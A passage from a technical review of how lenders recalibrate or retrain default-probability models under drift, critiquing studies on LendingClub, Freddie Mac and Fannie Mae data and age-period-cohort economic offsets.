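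| Loan | Old PD | Outcome | Merge 3 and 4 | Add 5 | Merge 6 and 7 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 4% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 9% | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 6 | 13% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The new PDs add up to three, the number of defaults. But eight loans are too few to justify a PD of 0% or 100%, and if a later borrower with a PD of 0% defaults, the log loss is infinite. With thousands of loans, the steps are more reliable, though the steps at either end may still contain few defaults.

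*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* cites earlier experiments in which isotonic regression matched or beat Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 cases. A lender should not rely on that number, because 1,000 loans with a 6% default rate contain only 60 defaults. Isotonic regression fits a step curve and estimates a separate default rate for each step, so a curve with ten steps needs about 1,000 defaults for a margin of error of ±20% on each rate.

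| Method | Numbers fitted | Defaults needed (rough guide) | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | 1 | 100 for ±20% on the level, 400 for ±10% | None |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Several hundred | None if the slope is positive |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | About 100 per step | Creates ties |

### Two recalibrated models tested on later loans

A large improvement after recalibration doesn't prove that a model had lost calibration over time. *CredWise* trained XGBoost on LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on loans from 2018. Sigmoid scaling, fitted without 2018 outcomes, cut the ECE from 0.286 to 0.059. However, the model was trained with extra weight on defaults, which inflates PDs from the start. If the weights made defaults and repayments count equally in total, as is common, a borrower with a true PD of 15.75% would have received a predicted PD of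 about 43%. This excess of 27 percentage points would account for nearly all of the original error.

*Calibrated Credit Intelligence* (Nayak, 2026) describes a system that averages the predictions of two models trained on the Home Credit competition data. One is a Bayesian neural network, which samples many plausible sets of weights to estimate its uncertainty, and the other is a gradient boosting model with a penalty for differences between groups. Nayak trained both on earlier weeks, calibrated their combined predictions on later ones and tested on weeks after that. The paper doesn't describe a gap between calibration and testing in which the calibration loans' outcomes could become known.

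The calibration step is temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by one number, T. The system's final expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015, compared with 0.020 to 0.032 for seven other models. Nayak gives no ECE for the system before temperature scaling, so the contribution of that step is unknown.

A bigger problem is that the reported Brier score of 0.087 looks too high for the 3.14% default rate that Medina and Kong give for these data. Predicting 3.14% for everyone would score 0.030. An ECE of 0.015 limits the reliability error to 0.015, because no gap between predicted and observed default rates can exceed 1, so the Brier score should be at most about 0.045. The Brier score and ECE can both be correct only if the test data had a default rate of about 8% or more.

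Temperature scaling is also a poor way to correct a shift in level. In the example portfolio, a temperature of about 1.18 restores the average PD to 8.7%. But the scaled PDs are 3.5% for the safest loans, of which 3% defaulted, and 23.5% for the riskiest, of which 26% defaulted. Adding a constant to the log-odds comes closer to the observed rates with the same number of parameters.

### Nine years of updates at LendingClub

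Rahman and Tabassum compared recalibration with retraining over a longer period. Their file contains 1.35 million LendingClub loans. They trained XGBoost on ten features of loans made before 2010, then tested four update policies on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018:

- No updates.
- Yearly recalibration, using isotonic regression on the previous year's loans.
- Yearly retraining on the previous three years' loans.
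- Updates triggered by drift, meaning a change in the distribution of borrowers' features.

The triggered policy averages a measure of change in the numerical features and one in the categorical features. If the average is low, the policy does nothing. If it is moderate, the policy recalibrates the model, but only when the latest ECE is at least 0.094. If it is high, the policy retrains the model, and also recalibrates it when the ECE or AUC has crossed its alarm level. A retraining costs five units and a recalibration costs one.

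| Policy | Mean ECE | Mean AUC | Mean Brier score | Volatility | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.035 | 0.608 | 0.1468 | 0.0321 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.026 | 0.608 | 0.1449 | 0.0422 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.025 | 0.661 | 0.1400 | 0.0309 | 45 |
| Updates triggered by drift | 0.032 | 0.641 | 0.1429 | 0.0286 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration reduced ECE by 87% as much as retraining did, at a fifth of the cost. Only retraining improved the ranking. Some of that improvement may have come from having more data, because LendingClub was still a small company before 2010.

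Volatility is the average change in AUC and ECE from one year to the next:

V = Σ (|AUC_t − AUC_{t−1}| + |ECE_t − ECE_{t−1}|) / (T − 1)

Yearly recalibration raised volatility by about a third, while triggered updates had the lowest volatility. Rahman and Tabassum concluded that selective updates can be better than updating on a fixed schedule.

That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. A model with an AUC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.20 every year has zero volatility, although its PDs are badly wrong. If a lender cuts the ECE from 0.10 to 0.02 and keeps it there, the model's volatility rises even though its calibration has improved.

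Rahman and Tabassum also tested a version of the triggered policy with one fewer recalibration. Its mean ECE was lower, at 0.026 instead of 0.032, but its volatility was higher, at 0.0349. They preferred the version with the extra recalibration, although its PDs were less accurate on average.

The researchers also chose the drift thresholds after trying 69 combinations on the same nine years. Setting the thresholds on the early years and testing them on the later ones would have been fairer. The 95% intervals for volatility overlap widely, at 0.026 to 0.069 for triggered updates and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. The estimate for the model without updates, 0.0321, falls outside its own interval of 0.033 to 0.078. The researchers calculated the intervals by drawing years at random, which breaks up the sequence of years that volatility is supposed to measure.

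The stated cost is also five units too high for one retraining and two recalibrations, which should cost seven. The difference may be for initial training, but the policies without retraining aren't charged for that.

Timing is a more serious problem for lenders. At the start of 2014, the yearly policies would use the outcomes of loans made in 2013, most of which still had years to run. Even with a 12-month outcome window, the newest complete vintage would be 2012. Rahman and Tabassum acknowledge assuming that the outcomes were known. Their file also leaves out unfinished loans, which distorts default rates in the later years. Under the policy of never updating, at least two of the nine years had an ECE of 0.094 or more, and those two account for about 60% of the policy's total error. If they were late years, much of the apparent loss of calibration may come from the missing loans.

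Another weakness of the triggered policy is that it does nothing if borrowers' default risk doubles while their features stay the same, even after the outcomes have revealed the error.

### Reacting to changes that do not last

Rahman and Tabassum suggest that yearly recalibration raised volatility because isotonic regression overfitted noise in small samples. Chance is unlikely to explain the volatility in the later years, since the 2016 vintage had 293,057 loans, enough to estimate its default rate to within about 0.15 percentage points.

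Changes in the default rate itself are a likelier cause. The recorded rate fell by about 7 points between the 2017 and 2018 loans, so a correction that fitted 2017 perfectly would have been that much too high in 2018 if the mix of borrowers had stayed the same. (Unfinished loans probably exaggerate that fall.)

A simple model shows when it is better not to follow the latest default rate. Suppose the average log-odds of default vary around a known long-run level with variance s². Let r be the correlation between the year the lender learns from and the year it predicts. If the lender moves its PDs a fraction w of the way from the long-run level to the latest one, the variance of its error is

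s² × (1 − 2wr + w²)

With no adjustment (w = 0), this is s². With full adjustment (w = 1), it is 2s²(1 − r), which is worse than no adjustment whenever r is below 0.5. The best choice is w = r. If r is 0.4, roughly the serial correlation in the EU bank data described earlier, full adjustment gives 1.2s² and a 40% adjustment gives 0.84s².

Delay strengthens the case for a partial adjustment. If a correlation of 0.4 between consecutive years falls to 0.16 over two years, full adjustment gives a mean squared error of 1.68s². But a permanent change, such as a new definition of default, calls for full adjustment. The lender therefore needs to know why the rate changed before deciding how much to adjust.

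Chance is a problem for small portfolios. If a lender with 33 defaults a month reset its model's intercept every month, chance alone would typically move its PDs up or down by about 17%. Pooling 12 months of outcomes reduces this to about 5%.

The best test of how much recent data to use comes from advertising. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, recalibrating on the previous six hours of clicks increased the expected calibration error (ECE) in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the training run. Each six-hour sample contained at least 620,000 advertisement views, so too little data was probably not the main cause. In the run examined most closely, most of the increases occurred when predictions were too low in the recent sample but too high on the day being predicted, or the reverse.

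On the days when the comparison was possible, using 12 hours of data instead of six reduced the harmful cases from 13–17 to 3–5 of 36. With 24 hours, there were 9–11. A random 5% of the views from the 12-hour period gave 88% of the full sample's benefit, so covering more hours mattered more than having more views. Recalibrating only when the recent ECE was high did no better than recalibrating every time.

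These periods don't apply to lending, but the same problem can arise when a lender uses data from one unusual month. A sample of loans from several months may be a better guide than a larger sample from the latest month.

### How much history to train on

A lender that retrains must also decide whether to keep older loans in the training data. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, tested two approaches. A fixed-origin model is trained on all the old loans plus the new ones, while a rolling-window model drops the oldest period each time a new one is added. Each month or quarter, the researchers compared new models of both kinds with the current one on the latest loans with known outcomes, and the best performer went into use. They left a gap between each model's training loans and the loans it had to predict, to allow for the outcome window.

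| Loans | Original model, first period (AUC) | Original model, twelfth period | Updated model, twelfth period |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub personal loans | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| US small-business loans | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Indian two-wheeler loans | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

(The paper's summary table gives 0.725 for the last figure, but its monthly results and its stated improvement of about 3 points support 0.628.)

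Updating the models helped in all three datasets, although it didn't stop the decline for two-wheeler loans. Neither fixed-origin nor rolling training was best everywhere. For LendingClub, the scores of the two versions of XGBoost never differed by more than 0.006 on the loans used to choose between them. For the small-business loans, the rolling version did better from the third quarter on. In the twelfth quarter, however, the newly trained rolling model scored 0.905, while the previous quarter's model scored 0.948. Comparing the models before replacing the older one avoided that drop.

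Amed and colleagues use "recalibration" to mean retraining, and they report no measure of calibration. This omission is serious because the default rate in their LendingClub data fell from 18.6% in training to 11.8% in production. A model that still predicted 18.6% on average would have overpredicted defaults by 58%, yet it could still have had the highest AUC in their comparison.

In a 2015 paper, *The roles of short-term and long-term memory in credit scoring*, Sousa, Gama and Brandão studied 16.7 million Freddie Mac mortgages made from 1999 to early 2013. Each year they fitted one model to the latest year's loans (short memory) and another to all loans so far (long memory). Both ranked the next year's borrowers better than a model left unchanged since 1999. The short-memory model ranked them better than the long-memory model throughout, especially from 2007, although the researchers had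 expected long memory to work better in stable years.

A smaller lender may not get the same result. The 2006 mortgages alone produced about 4,400 defaults within a year, so a lender with 1% of those loans would have had about 44. The test also used outcomes before a lender would have known them, which favours short memory. Earlier evidence was mixed. Sousa and colleagues had won a 2013 credit-scoring competition with a model trained on the longest window available. They cite a 2012 study of the UK loans that Hand had used, in which a continuously updated model did no better than one fitted to the 1993 loans.

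All of these comparisons measure how well models rank borrowers, and the training window that gives the best ranking may still give default probabilities that are too high or too low overall. A model fitted to a single crisis year will predict default rates close to that year's, while training on mixed conditions reduces the error. A lender can handle ranking and overall level separately by training on a long history and then setting the intercept to match the default rate it expects in the coming period.

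Another compromise is to keep old loans but give them less weight. *A Set-Sequence Model for Time Series* (2025) refits a mortgage model every year with weights that halve every 24 months, so a four-year-old observation counts a quarter as much as a new one. This improved on a model without retraining or weighting, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of retraining from that of weighting.

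A lender can also choose old loans by their similarity to new applications. Qian and colleagues did this with adversarial validation:

1. Label the old loans 0 and the new ones 1, ignoring defaults.
2. Train a classifier to tell them apart.
3. Use its predictions to find the old loans that look most like new ones.

On LendingClub loans from 2018 to 2020, the classifier had an AUC of 0.968, so it easily distinguished the two groups. The default models' results were much closer together.

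| Use of the old loans | AUC on later loans |
|---|---|
| Use all of them | 0.7237 |
| Best cut-off date | 0.7256 |
| Weight them by similarity | 0.7202 |
| Keep only the 75% most similar | 0.7315 |
| Train on all, but decide when to stop training using the 40% most similar | 0.7327 |

The gain is less certain than it looks, because Qian and colleagues chose the cut-off date and both percentages based on results from the test loans. They also used only finished loans, and many of the test loans were less than a year old. The method needs no new outcomes, but it addresses only covariate shift. If borrowers with the same features have become riskier, old loans that resemble new ones still give the wrong default rate.

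### Deciding between recalibration and retraining

Recalibration is enough when the old model's PDs still rank borrowers correctly and errors don't differ much between groups with the same PD. LendingClub came close to meeting these conditions between 2013 and 2016. In the audit by Shoeibi and colleagues, a single shift removed most of the ECE, and new models ranked borrowers only slightly better than the old one.

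Retraining is necessary when groups with the same PD have begun to default at different rates, like the salaried and self-employed borrowers in the earlier example. A new model can assign them different PDs if the lender records employment type.

A lender can check which case applies by splitting its newest complete vintage at random. It uses one half to recalibrate the old model and train a new one, then compares the two models' Brier scores and each group's O:E ratio on the other half. If the new model is only slightly better, it may not be worth validating. Before replacing the old model, the lender should repeat the comparison on the next vintage, because a random split doesn't test whether the improvement lasts.

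How often a lender can practically recalibrate or retrain a model depends on the loan product. In interviews for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, an employee of a large bank said the bank updated its behavioural models every month for all loan categories. Another lender updated less regularly, although its products included seven-day and 28-day loans, whose outcomes arrive quickly enough for monthly updates. A mortgage lender would have to wait a year or more for outcomes.

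Building a new model adds further delay, and Sousa and colleagues put the time from extracting the data to using a new scoring model at 9 to 18 months. In the meantime, the lender can adjust the old model's intercept, which corrects the overall level of its predictions but not the errors between groups.

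## Models that include the economic cycle

Recalibration and retraining correct a model after its PDs have become inaccurate. Adding a term for the economy is meant to prevent the error. Suppose a car lender made mostly used-car loans before a recession and mostly new-car loans after it. A model without this term will attribute some of the recession's defaults to used cars, and the lender will then overcharge used-car buyers in the recovery.

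A lender can arrange its data with one row per loan per month, until the loan defaults or the borrower repays it. Each row records whether the loan defaulted that month, so the lender can separate the effects of the loan's age and the calendar date from those of the borrower's features.

### Age, period and cohort

An age-period-cohort model splits the risk of default into three functions:

log-odds of default = F(a) + G(v) + H(t)

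Here a is the loan's age, v its vintage and t the calendar month. F is the lifecycle, the usual pattern of risk as a loan ages. G is the credit quality of each vintage, and H is the environment, mainly the economy. The PD is the chance that a loan still running will default that month. If F is −6, G is 0.3 and H is 0.5, the log-odds are −5.2 and the monthly PD is 0.55%. If H were zero, the PD would be 0.33%.

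The difficulty is that a loan's age equals the calendar date minus its origination date, or a = t − v. For any number σ,

[F(a) + σa] + [G(v) + σv] + [H(t) − σt] = F(a) + G(v) + H(t)

because a + v − t is always zero. As *Discrete-Time Survival Models with Neural Networks* (2024) points out, there are infinitely many solutions, one for each σ. The loans reveal the bends in each function, such as a sudden recession, but not the slopes.

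Suppose that, at every age, each year's loans have log-odds of default 0.1 higher than the previous year's. Borrowers may be getting riskier in a stable economy. Or borrowers may be unchanged while a worsening economy adds 0.1 to the log-odds each year, with a lifecycle that slopes down more (or up less) than in the first explanation. Both explanations fit the past equally well. But if the lender assumes that the economy will stay as it is now, the second gives 26% lower odds of default three years ahead for the same loans.

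The lender needs an outside assumption to set the slopes. Breeden and Leonova (2023), in *Stabilizing machine learning models with Age-Period-Cohort inputs for scoring and stress testing*, assume that the environment has no long-run trend, which amounts to assuming that a through-the-cycle PD exists. They consider this reasonable for data that span more than one recession, but not for data that cover only a few years of expansion or contraction.

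For shorter histories, Breeden (2016) used older economic data in *Incorporating lifecycle and environment in loan-level forecasts and stress tests*. He related the environment function of a small US car-loan portfolio from 2007 to 2012 to unemployment and income, extended the fitted line back to about 1990 and subtracted its trend. The economic variables explained 60% of the variation in the environment function both before and after this correction, so the fit did not favor either version. The 2024 neural-network study instead chooses the slope that best fits economic data from the same years as the loans, because a short period may have a real trend.

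Yin and colleagues use differences between states. If house prices fall in one state but not in another, the difference in defaults helps separate the effect of house prices from that of the vintage. A trend common to every state could still come from either.

### The fixed offset

Once the lender has F and H, it fits the borrower model around them:

log-odds for borrower i = F(a) + H(t) + c₀ + c₁s₁ + … + cₖsₖ

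The s's are the borrower's features and the c's are the weights to estimate. F and H together form an offset, a term whose weight the lender fixes at 1. In gradient boosting, the trees start from the offset and fit only what the offset leaves unexplained, so they are less likely to use a borrower feature as a stand-in for the recession. A neural network adds the offset at its final step.

The formula has no G, because the borrower features are supposed to explain why some vintages are riskier than others. Any part of that difference they don't explain remains as an error for the whole vintage.

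To make a prediction, the lender enters the loan's future ages and a forecast of H into the model. If the lender uses an average H instead of a forecast, the same borrower weights give a through-the-cycle PD. As with other survival methods, the lender also needs the probability that each loan is still active.

### Gains in ranking

Breeden and Leonova, who both work for the company Deep Future Analytics, tested the method on 622,452 US mortgages, of which 4,346 defaulted. They compared boosted trees and neural networks with and without the offset, using the Gini coefficient (2 × AUC − 1). Without the offset, both kinds of model ranked borrowers less well on new loans and in a later period, but neither got worse with it. The later period was economically calm, and the researchers did not test whether the models predicted the right number of defaults.

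Many lenders left 2020 and 2021 out of their training data because defaults no longer followed unemployment during the pandemic. Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, kept those years and used H to capture the combined effect of job losses, government support and payment holidays. He estimated F and H from the full history of Fannie Mae's mortgage data, trained borrower models on two-year periods and tested each model on every period. The table shows Gini coefficients without and then with the offset.

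| Model and training period | Tested on 2016–17 | Tested on 2018–19 | Tested on 2020–21 | Tested on 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2016–17 | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.46, 0.73 | 0.54, 0.52 |
| Logistic regression, 2020–21 | 0.58, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.47, 0.74 | 0.51, 0.50 |
| Boosted trees, 2016–17 | 0.62, 0.67 | 0.59, 0.61 | 0.45, 0.73 | 0.54, 0.52 |
| Boosted trees, 2020–21 | 0.53, 0.61 | 0.53, 0.55 | 0.52, 0.75 | 0.42, 0.52 |

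The large gains are all in the 2020–21 tests. H adds the same amount to every loan in a given month, so it can't change how the model ranks borrowers within that month. In the published version, Breeden therefore attributes the gains to better training. But the models trained on 2016–17 gained just as much, even though the economy was calm in those years and the offset had little to remove. When tested on 2018–19 or 2022–23, these models gained almost nothing.

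A likelier explanation is that the Gini coefficient compared loans across different months. Suppose 1,000 loans have a default rate of 0.2% in one month and 2% in another, and a model assigns every loan the correct average default rate for its month. The model's Gini is zero within each month but 0.41 across the two, because it ranks every loan in the second month as riskier than every loan in the first. Breeden's tests used the actual environment function, so the models with an offset already had information about which months of 2020 and 2021 were bad.

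The bottom-right cell is better evidence that the offset improves training. Boosted trees trained on pandemic data had a Gini of 0.42 on 2022–23 data without the offset and 0.52 with it. The offset made almost no difference to models trained on other periods. When Breeden tested the same trees on Freddie Mac loans, the offset raised the Gini from 0.37 to 0.47. It seems to have kept the trees from learning patterns specific to the pandemic. Logistic regression showed no such gain. Even with the offset, the pandemic-trained trees ranked 2022–23 borrowers no better than trees trained on 2016–17 data without it, so these results don't support Breeden's conclusion that including pandemic data improves the scores.

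### Little evidence on calibration

Neither mortgage study reports a measure of calibration, but the 2016 car-loan study compares predicted and actual default rates. Breeden fitted the model on data up to the end of 2012 and predicted defaults for 2013, using the actual economic data and the new loans made that year. The average error was −3.9%.

That error is small, but the test was easy because it covered one year without a recession and the model did not have to forecast the economy. The portfolio had only about 20 to 50 defaults a month in earlier years, so chance alone could produce an error of around 10%. In a separate test on 2011 and 2012, the offset raised the Gini from 0.47 to 0.60, though comparing loans across months may explain part of that gain too.

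### A survival model under simulated drift

*Incorporating data drift to perform survival analysis on credit risk* (Peng and Lessmann, 2026) measures probability errors under artificial drift. Its model predicts whether a Freddie Mac mortgage will fall behind in the next 12 months, using the borrower's features, the loan's age and the gap between the actual and scheduled balances. A final isotonic regression recalibrates the predicted probabilities. The model has no term for the calendar date or the economy.

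The researchers altered interest rates, balances and loan-to-value ratios, and changed loans' payment status at random to reach a chosen monthly delinquency rate. The table gives results for the 2020 loans. Recalibration left the AUC unchanged to three decimal places.

| Simulated drift | Monthly delinquency rate | AUC | Brier score before recalibration | Brier score after recalibration | Brier score of XGBoost |
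|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Jumps from 2.5% to 10% | 0.812 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.126 |
| Incremental | Climbs from 2.5% to 12% | 0.836 | 0.168 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| Recurring | Moves between 2.5% and 9.5% over a year | 0.696 | 0.222 | 0.115 | 0.144 |

As in the 2017 benchmark, nearly all of the improvement from recalibration must be in calibration, but drift may not have caused the miscalibration. Peng and Lessmann split the data by loan rather than by date, so the model never had to predict a later period, and its training loans had been through the same simulated changes as the test loans.

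The original PDs were probably also wrong from the start, perhaps because the model gave extra weight to the rarer outcome. One of their variants skipped the isotonic step and gave more weight to training loans that resembled the test loans. This should have changed little, because a random split already makes the two sets similar, yet the Brier score under sudden drift fell from 0.186 to 0.105.

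The comparison with older survival models is also doubtful. Peng and Lessmann write that their model consistently outperforms these models, but for loans from 2000 the Cox model, a standard survival method, had lower (better) Brier scores, at 0.052 to 0.108 against 0.188 to 0.203. The two models had similar AUCs, so the size of the gap suggests that Peng and Lessmann scored them on different outcomes.

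A simulation can only test a model against the changes its designers chose. This one raises risk by changing payment status at random. To move the average monthly rate from 2.5% to 10%, it must make about 7.7% of up-to-date loans delinquent. A loan with a 1% risk then has a risk of 8.6%, and one with a 10% risk has 16.9%. The riskier loan always stays riskier, so an isotonic curve can correct the PDs. In a real downturn, a safer group of loans may become riskier than another group, and an isotonic curve can't correct that change in ranking.

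The simulated delinquencies are also unlike real ones. If delinquencies are independent from month to month, a loan with a 10% monthly risk has a 72% chance of falling behind at least once in a year, but real borrowers who are behind one month are often still behind the next. Because the researchers set the size and timing of the drift, the results can't show how often lenders face such drift or how large it is.

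### The forecast that remains

The main objection to putting the economy in the model is that the lender still has to forecast it, and any forecast error affects every PD. If the lender expects H to be 0.1 and it turns out to be 0.6, every borrower's true odds of default are 1.65 times the predicted odds, so a borrower with a predicted PD of 5% has a true PD of 8%.

The available tests suggest that this error can be large. Yin and colleagues tested a hazard model for 2006–2012, and its typical error more than tripled when it was not given the economic conditions that followed. Kiefer and Mayock's perfect-foresight regressions still made large errors when fitted to a single year of data. In Breeden's car-loan study, unemployment and income left 40% of the variation in H unexplained, so even a perfect forecast of both would leave a typical error 63% as large as the error from assuming an average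 environment.

Models that leave out the economy can also predict poorly. Yin and colleagues also trained a loan-level model with terms for age and vintage but no economic variables. Its typical error in predicting default rates was 71% for 2006–2012 and 144% for 2013–2018, because the crisis vintages had shaped its estimate of how default risk changes as a loan ages. But in their preregistered test on small-business loans, adding economic variables to a simpler method made its forecasts worse, so a lender should check whether such variables would have improved past forecasts.

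Even so, the error is now confined to one visible number, H, which the lender can revise without refitting the borrower model. The lender can also revise it quickly, because every running loan, whatever its age, provides evidence about this month's H, and there is no need to wait for a vintage to finish its outcome window. With 33 defaults a month, three months of data would be enough to estimate its level to within about 20%. The Upstart Macro Index is a published estimate of this kind. However, a revision comes too late for loans that the lender has already priced.

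One number is also enough only if the economy changes every borrower's log-odds by the same amount. Breeden found no clear difference in H between credit-score bands in the Fannie Mae data, which supports this assumption. However, loan-to-value ratios were much more strongly linked with default for 2007 mortgages than for 2016 mortgages, which counts against the assumption. Payment holidays are another problem if riskier borrowers take more of them, as Rau and Shuaib found in the UK.

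The part of G that borrower features don't explain also matters for new loans. Breeden's vintage function shows that mortgages made from 2006 to 2008 and from 2022 to 2024 were unusually risky, even among borrowers in the same score band. The second rise would be expected under macroeconomic adverse selection, because mortgage rates more than doubled in 2022, but the newest loans had little history and the slope of G depends on the trend assumption. Breeden left this function out of the tested scores but advises lenders to track the unexplained vintage risk and add it to their forecasts.

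On this evidence, the objection is stronger than the reply on whether these models prevent calibration loss. The models make the loss easier to locate and correct, and the offset may help boosted trees learn from an abnormal period. A fair test of prevention would use only the forecast of H available when each loan began, then compare the model's O:E ratios with those of an ordinary model whose intercept the lender updates regularly. Breeden's studies don't make that comparison.
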